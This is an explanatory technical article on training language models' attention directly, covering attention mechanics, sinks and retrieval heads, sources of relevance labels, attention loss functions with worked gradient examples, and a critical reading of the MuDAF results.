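# Training a language model's attention directly, and what else changes when it is done

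## How attention works and what it means to train it

Attention is the part of a language model that moves information from one place in a text to another. For each token (a word or a piece of a word), the model computes how much to draw on every earlier token, and these shares are its attention weights. Developers usually train the model only to produce the right text, and the attention weights change in whatever way helps it do that. Attention supervision also trains the weights directly. A person or a program marks which parts of the input matter, and the training penalises the model when it attends to other parts.

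Question answering over several documents is the standard case. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave models real Google queries, such as who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and a search system had picked the others for their similarity to the question. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the correct passage and 56.1% when given no passages. When the correct passage was in the middle of 20 or 30, the model could do worse than with none. These 2023 scores don't show how well current models perform, but researchers still train and test models on this kind of task.

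Suppose a trainer wants a model to get better at answering questions from a set of twenty passages. The ordinary method is to give it the passages and a question, and penalise it for each wrong token in its answer. This penalty doesn't depend on whether the model used the passages, so a model that has already learned about Röntgen can avoid it without them. But if the trainer knows that passage 14 holds the answer, they can add a second penalty that shrinks as more of the model's attention goes to that passage. *MuDAF* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B in roughly this way.

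The mark on passage 14 is a relevance label, and the passage's attention mass is the sum of the attention weights on it. The second penalty acts on where the model attends. Where the model attends, whether it uses what the passage contains, and how it behaves on this task and others are three separate questions.

### From scores to weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. A transformer holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and updates it through a stack of layers. Inside a layer, learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching, and the value is the content that moves. The weights at one position are

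a = softmax(qK/√d)

where q is the query at that position, K is the matrix whose columns are the keys of all positions up to and including it, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. Each entry of qK/√d is an attention score. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so every weight is positive and the weights sum to 1. Later positions get a score of minus infinity, hence a weight of 0, since the model must not consult text that it has yet to predict.

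For example, a text might have four tokens: an opening marker, "Ada", "lost" and "her". The model is processing "her", and d is 4, so √d is 2.

| Token | Query times key | Score | e to the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opening marker | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Ada | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 |
| lost | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| her | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |

Without the division by 2, "Ada" would have an attention weight of 0.96. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. For random components with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of the dot product is d. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradient is almost zero, so training would change the model very little.

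The weights also always sum to 1. If the score of "Ada" rises from 3 to 4, its weight rises from 0.76 to 0.89, and the marker's weight falls from 0.10 to 0.04 even though its score hasn't changed. Any training that increases attention to one segment therefore reduces the total attention to the others.

Each layer runs many such computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices and attention weights. The 2017 design had eight heads per layer, and Llama-3.1-8B has about a thousand across all its layers. "The model's attention" in Llama therefore means about a thousand different distributions, and a trainer has to decide which of them to change.

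### Where a head reads and what it passes on

Once a head has its weights, it multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, and sends the sum through an output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a head's computation has two separable parts. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them and what it writes at the current position.

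Suppose each value in the example is a single number, and the values are 0, 5, 1 and 2. The weighted sum is then about 4.0, nearly all of it from "Ada". If the value of "Ada" is changed to 0 and the weights stay the same, the sum drops to 0.24. A loss computed on the table of weights would be identical in both cases.

A loss on one head's attention weights trains that head's query and key matrices and, through the vectors these act on, the earlier layers, but it does not directly train the head's value and output matrices. In principle, training could make the head attend to passage 14 exactly as intended while the head passed on nothing useful. Elhage and colleagues preferred to plot each attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector, which shows how much a head moves from each position. By the middle layers of a deep model, the vector at a given position also carries information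 that earlier heads have brought there, so attention to a word's position is only loosely attention to the word.

Attention weights still affect the model's output. *CAFE* (2025), which presents a method for answering questions over several documents, tested the effect of blocking attention from the question to particular documents. Blocking one irrelevant document left the score at 60.0, and blocking two left it at 59.5. Blocking one of the two documents that held the evidence lowered the score to 48.0, and blocking both lowered it to 29.5, about the same as with no documents. A model that cannot attend to the evidence cannot use it. Blocking experiments don't settle the harder question of whether attending more to the evidence leads the model to use it more.

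### Sinks, retrieval heads and induction heads

In trained models, the largest share of attention often goes to a token with no useful content, usually the first. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens attention sinks. They explained that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head that finds no good match must still put its weight somewhere, and the first token is visible from every later position. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found almost 80% of attention on the opening marker for a typical prompt in Llama 405B. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement in a model with 15 billion parameters, where the share averaged 46.7% across layers and was 83% in one of them.

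Removing sinks from a finished model damages it. When Xiao and colleagues let Llama-2-13B keep only its latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks worked almost as well, at 5.60, so their position matters far more than their content. Barbero and colleagues examined one head in Gemma 7B and found that the opening marker had the smallest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing when it attends there. They argue that sinks keep deep models from blending all their tokens together, and that long-context learning needs them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, dispute that sinks are necessary, since they suppressed them through other design and training choices without hurting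 language modelling. These findings are compatible if models trained with sinks come to depend on them. Attention supervision usually starts with such a model. In a head with a strong sink, most of the attention that training moves to passage 14 will come from the sink, so a head that was nearly inactive will start to affect the model's computation.

Retrieval heads copy tokens from earlier in the context into the model's output. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long unrelated text, asked the model about it, and tracked each head's attention while the model wrote its answer. They counted a hit when the token with the head's highest weight was in the hidden sentence and was also the token the model was producing. A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the sentence that it copies in this way. In every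 model family they tested, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Masking the top 50 heads cut every model's score on the test to below 50, while masking random heads reduced it much less. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token.

This narrow definition covers verbatim copying but, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues, may miss heads that retrieve by meaning, such as those that find a paraphrase. In the MuDAF work, Liu and colleagues found that some heads that pick out the right passage in multi-document questions differ from the copying heads, and that masking them hurt performance more than masking the copying heads. In the wider sense, a retrieval head is any head that locates relevant content and moves it to the position where the model needs it.

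An induction head continues patterns. Given text of the form A, B, … A, it finds the earlier A and raises the probability of B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because B and the second A start out with no information in common. A head in the first layer copies information about A into the position of B. The induction head, in the second layer, matches the second A against that information, attends to B and raises its probability. Elhage and colleagues found that such heads work even on repeated sequences of random tokens, and that they attend to the first token when the current token has not appeared before.

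### Three ways to change attention

Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and trains it further on inputs paired with the outputs its developers want. The loss is the same as in the original training, the negative log-probability of each correct next token:

L = −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

In fine-tuning, the loss is often summed over the answer tokens only. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9.

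Updating every parameter of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, so many trainers use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. They freeze an original matrix W and learn a correction to it, so that the layer computes with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% of that. Adapters on the query and key matrices directly change which tokens the heads attend to, and adapters on the value and output matrices change what information the heads pass on. Training so few parameters can still change the model's behaviour a lot, because the correction applies to every input, including those that look nothing like the training data.

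Output-only fine-tuning uses the next-token loss and nothing else. It still moves attention, because the gradient runs back through the attention weights to the query and key matrices. Gupta, You and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B in this way to name the relevant document in a list. Afterwards certain tokens at the end of the prompt, such as the final colon, attended mainly to the right document, most clearly in the middle layers. They give no matching picture from before the fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much of the pattern was new. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval scores in base models and in their fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions correlate above 0.8, which suggests that later training mostly keeps the heads it finds. (A correlation would miss a change that affected all of them alike.)

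The second way is to use a loss on the attention weights or scores themselves, usually added to the next-token loss with a factor λ that sets its strength. MuDAF applies it to eight selected heads. Liu and colleagues also trained the same base model with the next-token loss alone, because a comparison with the base model before this training would mix the effect of the attention loss with the effect of additional training. The version trained with the attention loss beat this control by 12.7% on average over their question-answering tests. Gupta and colleagues' method, BlockRank, adds an attention loss at one middle layer, but it also changes which tokens can attend to which. *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* (2025) is a purer case because its loss covers only the attention scores of induction heads, with no term for the output text.

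The third way is to steer attention at run time, which requires no training. *DSAS* (2025) replaces a finished model's attention module with one that identifies important paragraphs and amplifies attention to them. This raised average scores on multi-document questions by 0.9% to 4.2% in models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Removing the replacement module restores the original model, whereas trained changes stay in the parameters and are present in every later conversation, whether or not it involves multiple documents.

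### Word alignment in 2016

The idea of training attention directly is older than the transformer. *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019), recounts how attention entered language processing through machine translation. In those systems, the weights showed which words of the source sentence the model was using to produce the next word of the translation, so they could also serve as a word alignment, though a poor one. Conventional alignment programs did much better, partly because they had access to the finished translation.

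Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*, ran such a program over their Chinese-English training sentences and used its output as the target for the attention weights, with λ set to 0.3. The alignment error rate fell from 50.6 to 43.3, compared with 30.6 for the program itself, and translation quality, measured by BLEU, rose by an average of 2.2 points. Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah (2016), in *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation*, improved both alignment and translation with a similar loss. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) credits two more groups with the same approach in 2016.

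In one of their less successful experiments, Mi and colleagues first trained the attention side of the network on alignments, froze it, and then trained only the part that chooses the words. The alignments were slightly better than those of the ordinary system (an F1 score of 47.4 against 45.8), but the translations were far worse (20.4 against 14.2 on a combined error measure where lower is better). This is probably because the frozen part included the encoder, the network that reads the source sentence, which had been trained only for alignment. Training both parts together avoided the problem.

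Those systems each had one attention mechanism and one task. A current language model has a thousand or more attention heads, and it uses the same parameters to find an answer among twenty documents, write code and refuse harmful requests. Training that changes where the model attends could therefore change its behavior on other tasks too.

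## Where the relevance labels come from

The translation systems of 2016 got their relevance labels from alignment programs, which matched words across two languages. No such program exists for identifying which of twenty passages are relevant to a question, so trainers get labels from people, from other models, or from experiments on a model itself. These sources often disagree.

### Kinds of label

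People can mark the words that led them to a judgement. An annotator who classifies a post as hate speech also highlights the offending words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared several datasets with such marks, which covered 19% of the tokens in posts checked for hate speech and 46% in film reviews. The paper also measured how a model's confidence in the correct class changed when it was given only the marked words. On average, BERT, an older text classifier, became less confident, while the newer ModernBERT became more confident. Training on these labels assumes that the model can reach the judgement from the same words as the annotator, but whether it can seems to depend on the model.

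Question-answering datasets often come with gold passages, which their makers marked as containing the answer. These labels are easy to get in bulk. *MSA* (2026) describes a model with a very long memory that was further pre-trained on 159 billion tokens, with an extra loss that steers its internal choice of documents towards the correct evidence. This kind of training treats every other passage as unhelpful, even when one contains the same fact. Still, gold labels partly match what models already do. *AttnComp* (2025) measured each head's attention to annotated supporting sentences in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that heads in the middle layers picked them out best.

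An assistant model can also write the labels. In *CAT*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave one a few handwritten examples showing which words depend on which. In a word problem about eagles, for instance, the total of 65 depends on the numbers 20, 15 and 30. The assistant then linked the words of a whole training set in the same way. The researchers warn that it may introduce biases that the training data don't contain.

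People can label images by drawing a box around the relevant region, which assumes that the evidence is all in one place. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval*, consider hand-marking impractical at scale, so they take labels from the attention of a larger model that processes each page at higher resolution. In one version, they divide the larger model's attention when it is given the question by its attention when it is asked for a general description of the page. This discounts regions that the model attends to regardless of the question. Taking labels from attention assumes that the larger model attends to what its answer depends on.

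The last kind of label comes from removing a segment and measuring how the answer changes. *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025) takes a related approach, with labels based on how sensitive the task is to each token. Mohapatra (2026), in *UltraBERT-JEV*, combined removal with an assistant model. The assistant proposed up to ten sets of sentences as evidence for the known correct answer, and then answered the question with each set removed and with only that set present. Mohapatra kept the set S with the highest value of

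log p(correct | only S) − log p(correct | without S)

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 with only S and 0.3 without S, the value is about 1.1. The best of the ten becomes the label even if all ten are poor.

### Three senses of relevance

A segment can be relevant because a human reader would cite it, because the answer depends on it, or because the model reads it at a particular position. These criteria can select different segments. Suppose a two-step question, "Who directed the film that won the Palme d'Or in 1994?", comes after all the passages. Passage 6 names *Pulp Fiction* as the winner, and passage 14 names Quentin Tarantino as the director of *Pulp Fiction*. A reader would mark both passages, and a model that doesn't already know the answer needs both.

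The position where the model starts its answer, however, may never attend to passage 6. In a middle layer, a head at the word "1994" in the question can attend to passage 6 and copy the film's title to that position. In a later layer, the answer position can read the title from there and use it to find passage 14. The two passages can also be linked earlier, in passage 14 itself. Since passage 14 comes after passage 6, a head at "Pulp Fiction" in passage 14 can attend back to passage 6 and store the fact that this film won the prize. The answer position can then find passage 14 in a single step.

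*AttentionRetriever* (2026) found a similar order in multi-part questions. Earlier layers tended to focus on the paragraph for the part that can be answered first, and later layers gave higher ranks to the paragraphs for the parts that depend on that answer.

| Segment | Would a reader mark it? | Does removing it change the answer? | Does the answer position attend to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 6, with the winning film | Yes | Yes, unless the model remembers the fact | Not necessarily |
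| Passage 14, with the director | Yes | Yes, unless the model remembers the fact | Usually |
| Passage 14, when another passage repeats it | Yes | No | Possibly |
| An outdated passage with a different winner | No | No, if the model discounts it | Often |

A relevance label usually identifies only a segment, but an attention loss also needs a position from which the model should attend to that segment. If a trainer labels both passages as relevant and applies the loss at the answer position, the loss penalises a model that answers correctly by either of these routes. The model could reduce the penalty by attending to passage 6 again without using the information there. This would take attention away from something else, possibly passage 14.

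Mohapatra compared the three senses on the same 889 test examples, using an encoder (a model that reads text in both directions). The encoder's average attention was poor at ranking human-marked sentences, with an average precision of 0.25, where 1 is perfect. It was even worse at predicting how removing sentences would change the answer's probability, with a rank correlation of 0.09. ContextCite, which estimates each sentence's effect from many removals, reached a rank correlation of 0.64 but an average precision of only 0.41 on the human-marked sentences. Some of the mismatch comes from questions the encoder got wrong, because the comparison still used the evidence for the right answer. Averaging over all heads also hides the few that might have attended to the evidence.

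The senses overlap more in simpler tasks. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) found that the words people marked strongly affected whether models could predict the correct answer. But a close match between attention and human marks is weak evidence of this overlap if training produced the match. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that supervision can make attention look more like human reasoning without reducing accuracy.

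### Finding the evidence by intervention

*Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026) tested directly whether attention identifies the evidence that an answer depends on. The main tasks were artificial, so that the evidence was known in advance. Each text had 32 short blocks, and each block held one record, which paired a key with a value. A question about one key followed. In the simplest task, one record gave the answer. In the chain task, the first record pointed to a second, which pointed to a third, which held the value. In the update task, several records gave different values for the same key, and the last one was correct.

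Allchin trained five small transformers, each with six layers and 10.7 million parameters, from different random starting points. One never learned the chains, so the chain results cover the other four. To remove a block, Allchin added −10,000 to the attention scores of its tokens, in every layer and from every position outside the block. This reduced the attention weights on those tokens to practically zero without changing the other tokens' positions. A block is necessary if removing it changes the answer. A set of blocks is sufficient if the model still answers correctly when it can attend only to that set and the question.

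In the simplest task, removing the right block changed 98% of the answers, and removing another block at random changed none. The right block also got the most attention from the answer position in 99% of solved examples. Attention is a good label when one record matters and no other record resembles it.

The chains gave a different result. Allchin trained a separate small network, a selector, to choose three of the 32 blocks, and the transformer then had to answer from those three alone. Selectors of the same design learned from different labels:

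| Source of the labels | Correct answers on chains | Update-task selections that keep an outdated record |
|---|---|---|
| Known evidence | 99–100% | 0% |
| Attention from the answer position | 36–98% | 70–99% |
| Attention traced backwards | 98–99% | 91–100% |

The ranges cover the different transformers. All four solved the chains almost perfectly when they could see the whole text, so their accuracy did not show which would supply bad labels. For the worst one, the selector always kept the first and last records and never the middle one. That transformer had followed the middle link in earlier layers and at earlier positions, as in the film example. Swapping the loss functions made no difference. Under either loss, attention labels from this transformer led to 35% to 38% correct answers, and evidence labels led to 99%.

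The information was still in the attention weights, though at other positions. Allchin's backward trace starts with a score of 1 at the answer position and works down through the layers, updating each position's score by

rⱼ ← max(rⱼ, maxᵢ rᵢaᵢⱼ)

where aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, averaged over heads. In the film example, suppose the answer position gives a weight of 0.5 to "1994" in the question, and in a lower layer "1994" gives 0.6 to a word in passage 6. The trace scores that word at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, even if the answer position hardly attends to it directly. When Allchin kept the top three blocks by this score, with no selector, the transformers answered 90% to 99% of the chains correctly, compared with 41% to 87% for direct attention from the answer position. Adding up all the paths instead of keeping the strongest one was much less reliable (24% to 99%), since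 many weak paths could outweigh the one that carried the answer.

The trace doesn't distinguish current evidence from outdated evidence. In the update task, the transformers attended to every record with the right key, and later layers picked out the current one. The trace therefore includes outdated records but doesn't capture the later step in which the model discounts them. A removal test does distinguish the two, because removing an outdated record leaves the answer unchanged. This made little practical difference here, because three slots left room for the current record as well, and selectors trained on attention and on evidence both reached 93%.

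Pretrained models also attend to outdated facts. Given sentences such as "The code for NARO is 4821" and later corrections, Qwen2.5-3B answered 99% of questions correctly and Yi-1.5-9B answered 100% correctly. But in 58% of Qwen's correct answers and 72% of Yi's, the model gave an outdated record more attention than the current one. The attention sink, which fell on the first record, explains part of this. Excluding examples where an outdated record came first lowers the figures to 48% and 65%.

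The trace worked less well on these models than on the small ones. In a two-record chain written in ordinary language, it kept both records in at most a tenth of the solved examples, although the two records alone were enough for every answer. Single heads, which Allchin chose on separate examples, kept both in 39% to 71% of cases. The trace had averaged attention over heads, which obscured the signal in these individual heads. So a trainer can't assume that a trace through averaged attention will give usable labels for a full-sized model.

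Attention was still a good guide to what each position needed to read. The small transformers scored 94% to 100% on the chains when every position used attention to choose its own three blocks in each layer. But the answer position's attention did not reliably show everything the answer depended on. Allchin trained selectors without changing the transformers' own attention, so the experiments test the labels directly but provide only indirect evidence about the effects of using them to supervise attention.

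### Removal without known evidence

For real text, nobody knows the full evidence in advance, so Allchin also built labels from removals alone. The procedure removes each block in turn and labels it relevant if its removal lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.25, a drop of about 22% in probability. If no block qualifies, as when the text contains two copies of the fact, the procedure accepts any single block that preserves the answer by itself. On the artificial tasks, these labels matched the known evidence exactly in 87% of examples and included a sufficient set in 92%.

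The method needs one run of the model for each block. On Qwen2.5-3B, labelling 2,000 short texts of 16 records took 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card, but 600 texts of 128 records took two and a half hours. The method also fails when two separate chains lead to the same answer, because removing any one record leaves the other chain intact. In such examples, the labels contained a complete chain less than 7% of the time.

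On short Wikipedia texts with answers altered so that the model couldn't rely on memory, removal recovered the gold sentence in 92% of cases. Agreement was lower on research papers. In a pilot with 100 of them, 45% of the sentences found by removal were outside the paragraphs that annotators had marked. The model may have used evidence that the annotators didn't mark, or the method may have picked up shortcuts, and the pilot can't show which.

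### Labels that cover too little or too much

If a label includes passage 14 but omits passage 6, an attention loss penalizes attention to passage 6. The harm probably depends on whether the labels omit the same kind of evidence each time. The selector that never kept the middle record was trained on labels that usually left it out. Allchin's removal labels were complete for only 82% of chains, yet the selectors trained on them got more than 98% right, presumably because the gaps varied between examples.

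Kamp and colleagues compared narrow labels for hate speech, which kept only the words every annotator had highlighted, with wide labels, which kept any word at least one annotator had highlighted. For all four models they tested, the words in the wide labels came closer to being enough for classification on their own, and training attention on them mostly gave better results. The comparison used only one dataset and three training runs per setting, but it suggests that words annotators disagree about can still carry useful information.

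Very long labels cause a different problem. If a trainer marks a whole hundred-word passage for a fact that takes up five words, a loss on the attention mass is low wherever in the passage the attention falls, even on the final full stop. The model learns from this loss to find the passage, but has to learn which words matter from the next-token loss. A loss that rewards equal attention to every marked word instead penalises a head that correctly focuses on the director's name.

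Searching for the smallest set that preserves the answer can return a set that is too small. On the three-record chains, Allchin's search returned sets of about 1.5 blocks on average. When the transformer could see only the last record, it often gave the one value in view without following the chain. A model that sees only passage 14 can likewise answer "Quentin Tarantino" without any evidence that *Pulp Fiction* won the prize. Training on passage 14 alone would reward that guess, which fails when the passages name the directors of several films.

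## Turning the labels into a training loss

A relevance label has no effect on a model until the trainer turns it into a number that training can reduce. Most methods add this number to the ordinary loss on the output text:

total loss = output loss + λ × attention loss

When λ is 0, training is the same as output-only fine-tuning. A very large λ would improve the model's attention but make its answers worse.

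### The main attention losses

Most attention losses compare the attention weights a with a target distribution t, which also sums to 1. If a label covers four tokens, each can have a target of 0.25 and every other token a target of 0. In their 2016 translation system, Liu and colleagues split the target evenly whenever one word aligned with several others.

In the table, R is the set of relevant tokens, s is an attention score, and γ is a margin that the trainer chooses.

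| Loss | What it penalises | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error: ½ Σ (aᵢ − tᵢ)² | Any difference from the target, large ones most | Nothing in principle, but it barely moves a relevant token with almost no weight |
| Cross-entropy: −Σ tᵢ log aᵢ | Too little attention to tokens with a high target | How the remaining attention is divided among tokens with a target of 0 |
| Reverse KL: Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ/tᵢ) | Attention to tokens with a low target | To a large extent, whether the head covers every relevant token |
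| Attention mass: −log Σ aᵢ over R | Attention outside the relevant segment | Which words inside the segment get the attention |
| Margin: max(0, γ − (s_relevant − s_other)) | A relevant token that isn't far enough ahead | Everything, once the margin is reached |
| Contrastive, on queries and keys | Irrelevant passages whose keys match the query well | Attention to anything that isn't a passage |

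Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from the target to the attention weights, plus a constant, so the two train a model in the same way. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL. Suppose two distant facts each have a target of 0.5, and a head puts 0.999 of its attention on one and 0.001 on the other. The forward KL is 2.8, but the reverse KL is only 0.7. The forward KL pushes a head to cover all the labelled tokens, while the reverse KL mostly pushes it away from the unlabelled ones.

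The reverse KL is infinite if a token with any attention has a target of 0, so every such token needs a target above 0. *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used the reverse KL to train a model that translates videos of American Sign Language. Software marked the hands and face in each frame, and a patch fully inside the marked area had about 7.4 times the target of a patch fully outside it. Before computing the loss, the researchers rescaled the attention weights to sum to 1 within each frame. The loss therefore trains the model to attend more to the hands and face than to the rest of the frame, but it doesn't constrain how much attention each frame gets.

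*EASE-TTT* (2026) describes a method that briefly trains a model on each new question before the model answers it. Its target puts most of the attention on the selected evidence and a little on the rest of the text. According to the paper, this is more stable than a hard mask and doesn't force the model to ignore useful text that the selection missed. A soft target also gives training a point at which to stop, whereas a hard target keeps pushing the scores further apart because softmax weights never reach exactly 1.

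A margin loss is designed to fall to 0 once the relevant token has sufficiently more weight than the token it is compared with, about 20 times as much when γ = 3. *CAT*, the method whose labels come from an assistant model, uses a margin loss, while the loss in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* rewards attention to some tokens and penalizes attention to others.

Different losses did best in the few direct comparisons. In translation, Liu and colleagues got 39.4 BLEU with squared error, 39.6 with a version of the attention-mass loss and 40.0 with cross-entropy. *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries* (2020) tested the same three losses on turning questions into database queries, and squared error did best, 0.6% ahead of cross-entropy and 1.5% ahead of the mass loss.

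Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, trained classifiers on head scans with a loss that pulls the attention across a scan's slices towards a bell curve. They measured how well the attention picked out the slices that radiologists had marked, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The attention scored 0.834 with squared error as the loss, 0.871 with forward KL and 0.869 with reverse KL. The choice of loss hardly affected the accuracy of the diagnosis, which was 0.924, 0.925 and 0.919 respectively.

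### One step of training

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows what happens to each token. The log of a softmax weight is the token's score minus the log of the softmax's denominator. Since the targets sum to 1, the loss is

−Σ tᵢ log aᵢ = log Σ exp(sⱼ) − Σ tᵢsᵢ

The derivative of the first term with respect to sᵢ is exp(sᵢ)/Σ exp(sⱼ), which is aᵢ. The derivative of the second is tᵢ. The gradient on each score is therefore

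aᵢ − tᵢ

or the attention weight minus the target. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction.

Take a head that puts 0.70 of its attention on the sink, 0.10 on the relevant token, 0.15 on a distractor and 0.05 elsewhere (treated here as one token). The relevant token has a target of 1. A step of size 1 on the scores gives:

| Token | Weight before | Change in score | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
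| Sink | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.45 |
| Relevant token | 0.10 | +0.90 | 0.32 |
| Distractor | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.17 |
| Elsewhere | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.06 |

Both the relevant token and the distractor gained weight, even though the loss lowered the distractor's score. The sink had the most weight, so its score fell furthest, and the softmax's denominator shrank to 77% of its earlier value, so any token whose score fell by less than 0.26 gained weight.

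The distractor's gain is temporary if training continues. After a second step, the weights are about 0.26, 0.56, 0.13 and 0.05, and the distractor's weight is below its starting value. But with a small λ or a short training run, a head may stop partway. It would then favour the relevant token over the distractor more than before, but still pass on more of the distractor's content, because less of its attention goes to the nearly empty sink.

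Squared error does worse on this example. The softmax multiplies its gradient by the token's current weight. The same step raises the relevant token's score by only 0.13 and also raises the distractor's by 0.04. If the relevant token had a weight of 0.001, squared error would raise its score by about 0.002 at most, compared with almost 1 for cross-entropy. This matters for attention supervision because the trainer often wants to change heads that ignore the relevant passage.

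In a real model, training changes the scores through the queries and keys, so it can't set each score separately. For cross-entropy, the gradient on the query is Σ (aᵢ − tᵢ)kᵢ/√d, where kᵢ is the key of token i. A training step therefore moves the query towards the relevant token's key and away from the attention-weighted average of the keys. If the distractor's key resembles the relevant one, its score can rise too. This is likely when a search system has picked the distractors for their similarity to the question. *OISD* (2026), which trains an earlier layer to attend as the last layer does, traces the gradient of a different loss through the softmax to the query in the same way.

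### MuDAF

To choose which heads of Llama-3.1-8B to train in MuDAF, Liu and colleagues first marked the gold passages by hand for 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually need facts from two Wikipedia passages. For each head, they added up the attention from the last token of the prompt to each passage, and counted a passage as attended if the sum exceeded a threshold. The head's score is the F1 between the attended passages and the gold ones. For example, a head that attends to one of two gold passages and to one irrelevant passage has a precision and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.5.

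The scores fell smoothly from the best head to the worst, with no clear line between retrieval heads and others. Liu and colleagues drew eight heads at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), rather than taking the highest-scoring heads, which they report was neither the best nor the most robust choice. At their example value of τ = 0.05, a head that scores 0.05 higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn. All eight heads were in layers 13, 16 and 17.

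The attention loss never uses the attention weights themselves. It takes the query q at the last token of the question and averages the keys of all the tokens in each passage P into one vector k̄. The loss is

−log [exp(cos(q, k̄_gold)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(q, k̄_P)/τ)]

where cos is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over all the passages, and τ is again a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates them. It falls as the gold passage's average key points in the same direction as the query and the other passages' keys point elsewhere. In practice, Liu and colleagues joined the vectors of all eight heads end to end and computed one similarity for each passage, which was more stable than a separate loss for each head. It also means that one head can make up for another.

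This loss leaves much of a head's attention unconstrained. The sink isn't a passage, so a head could separate the passages perfectly and still put most of its attention on the sink. Cosine similarity also ignores the vectors' lengths, which affect the actual attention scores.

Averaging the keys can even rank passages in the wrong order. Suppose passage A has 100 tokens, five with a score of 6 and the rest with a score of 0, while all 100 tokens of passage B have a score of 1. The average key gives A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 1, although the head puts almost eight times as much attention on A as on B. The approximation is poor when a few words hold the answer, although Liu and colleagues argue that averaging works as well as using each token's key.

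Even so, the training did move attention. One head's retrieval score rose by 0.48, lifting it from 119th place to third. In the paper's worked examples, attention moved from the beginning of the prompt to the relevant passages.

Training used HotpotQA questions with extra distractor passages from related Wikipedia pages, and it updated all the model's parameters. The table compares the resulting model with the output-only control and with Meta's general-purpose fine-tuned version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The scores are F1, which measures the overlap in words between a model's answer and the correct one.

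| Test set | Output-only fine-tuning | MuDAF | Meta's Instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 46.8 | 69.6 | 54.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 50.5 | 66.2 | 44.0 |
| MuSiQue (LongBench) | 28.9 | 48.2 | 32.8 |
| Qasper (LongBench) | 29.2 | 40.0 | 44.7 |
| MuSiQue (ZeroSCROLLS) | 30.1 | 31.2 | 29.1 |
| Qasper (ZeroSCROLLS) | 41.6 | 47.9 | 51.8 |
| Average | 37.8 | 50.5 | 42.8 |

The paper gives the average gain over the control as 12.7%, but it is 12.7 points, or about a third of the control's score. The gain is large, but the control looks weak, because it scored 8 points below Meta's Instruct version on HotpotQA even after training on HotpotQA. MuDAF beats the Instruct version by 7.7 points on average, entirely because of questions over several documents. On Qasper, where each question is about a single research paper, the Instruct version scores higher both times. The HotpotQA result may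 also be slightly inflated, because Liu and colleagues chose the heads using the same HotpotQA questions that they later tested on.

The smallest gain was on the ZeroSCROLLS version of MuSiQue, where one question in five can't be answered from the passages and the model should decline to answer it. Liu and colleagues suspect that these questions limited the gain. A model trained always to find a gold passage might well become worse at noticing when there isn't one, but the paper doesn't report results separately for answerable and unanswerable questions.

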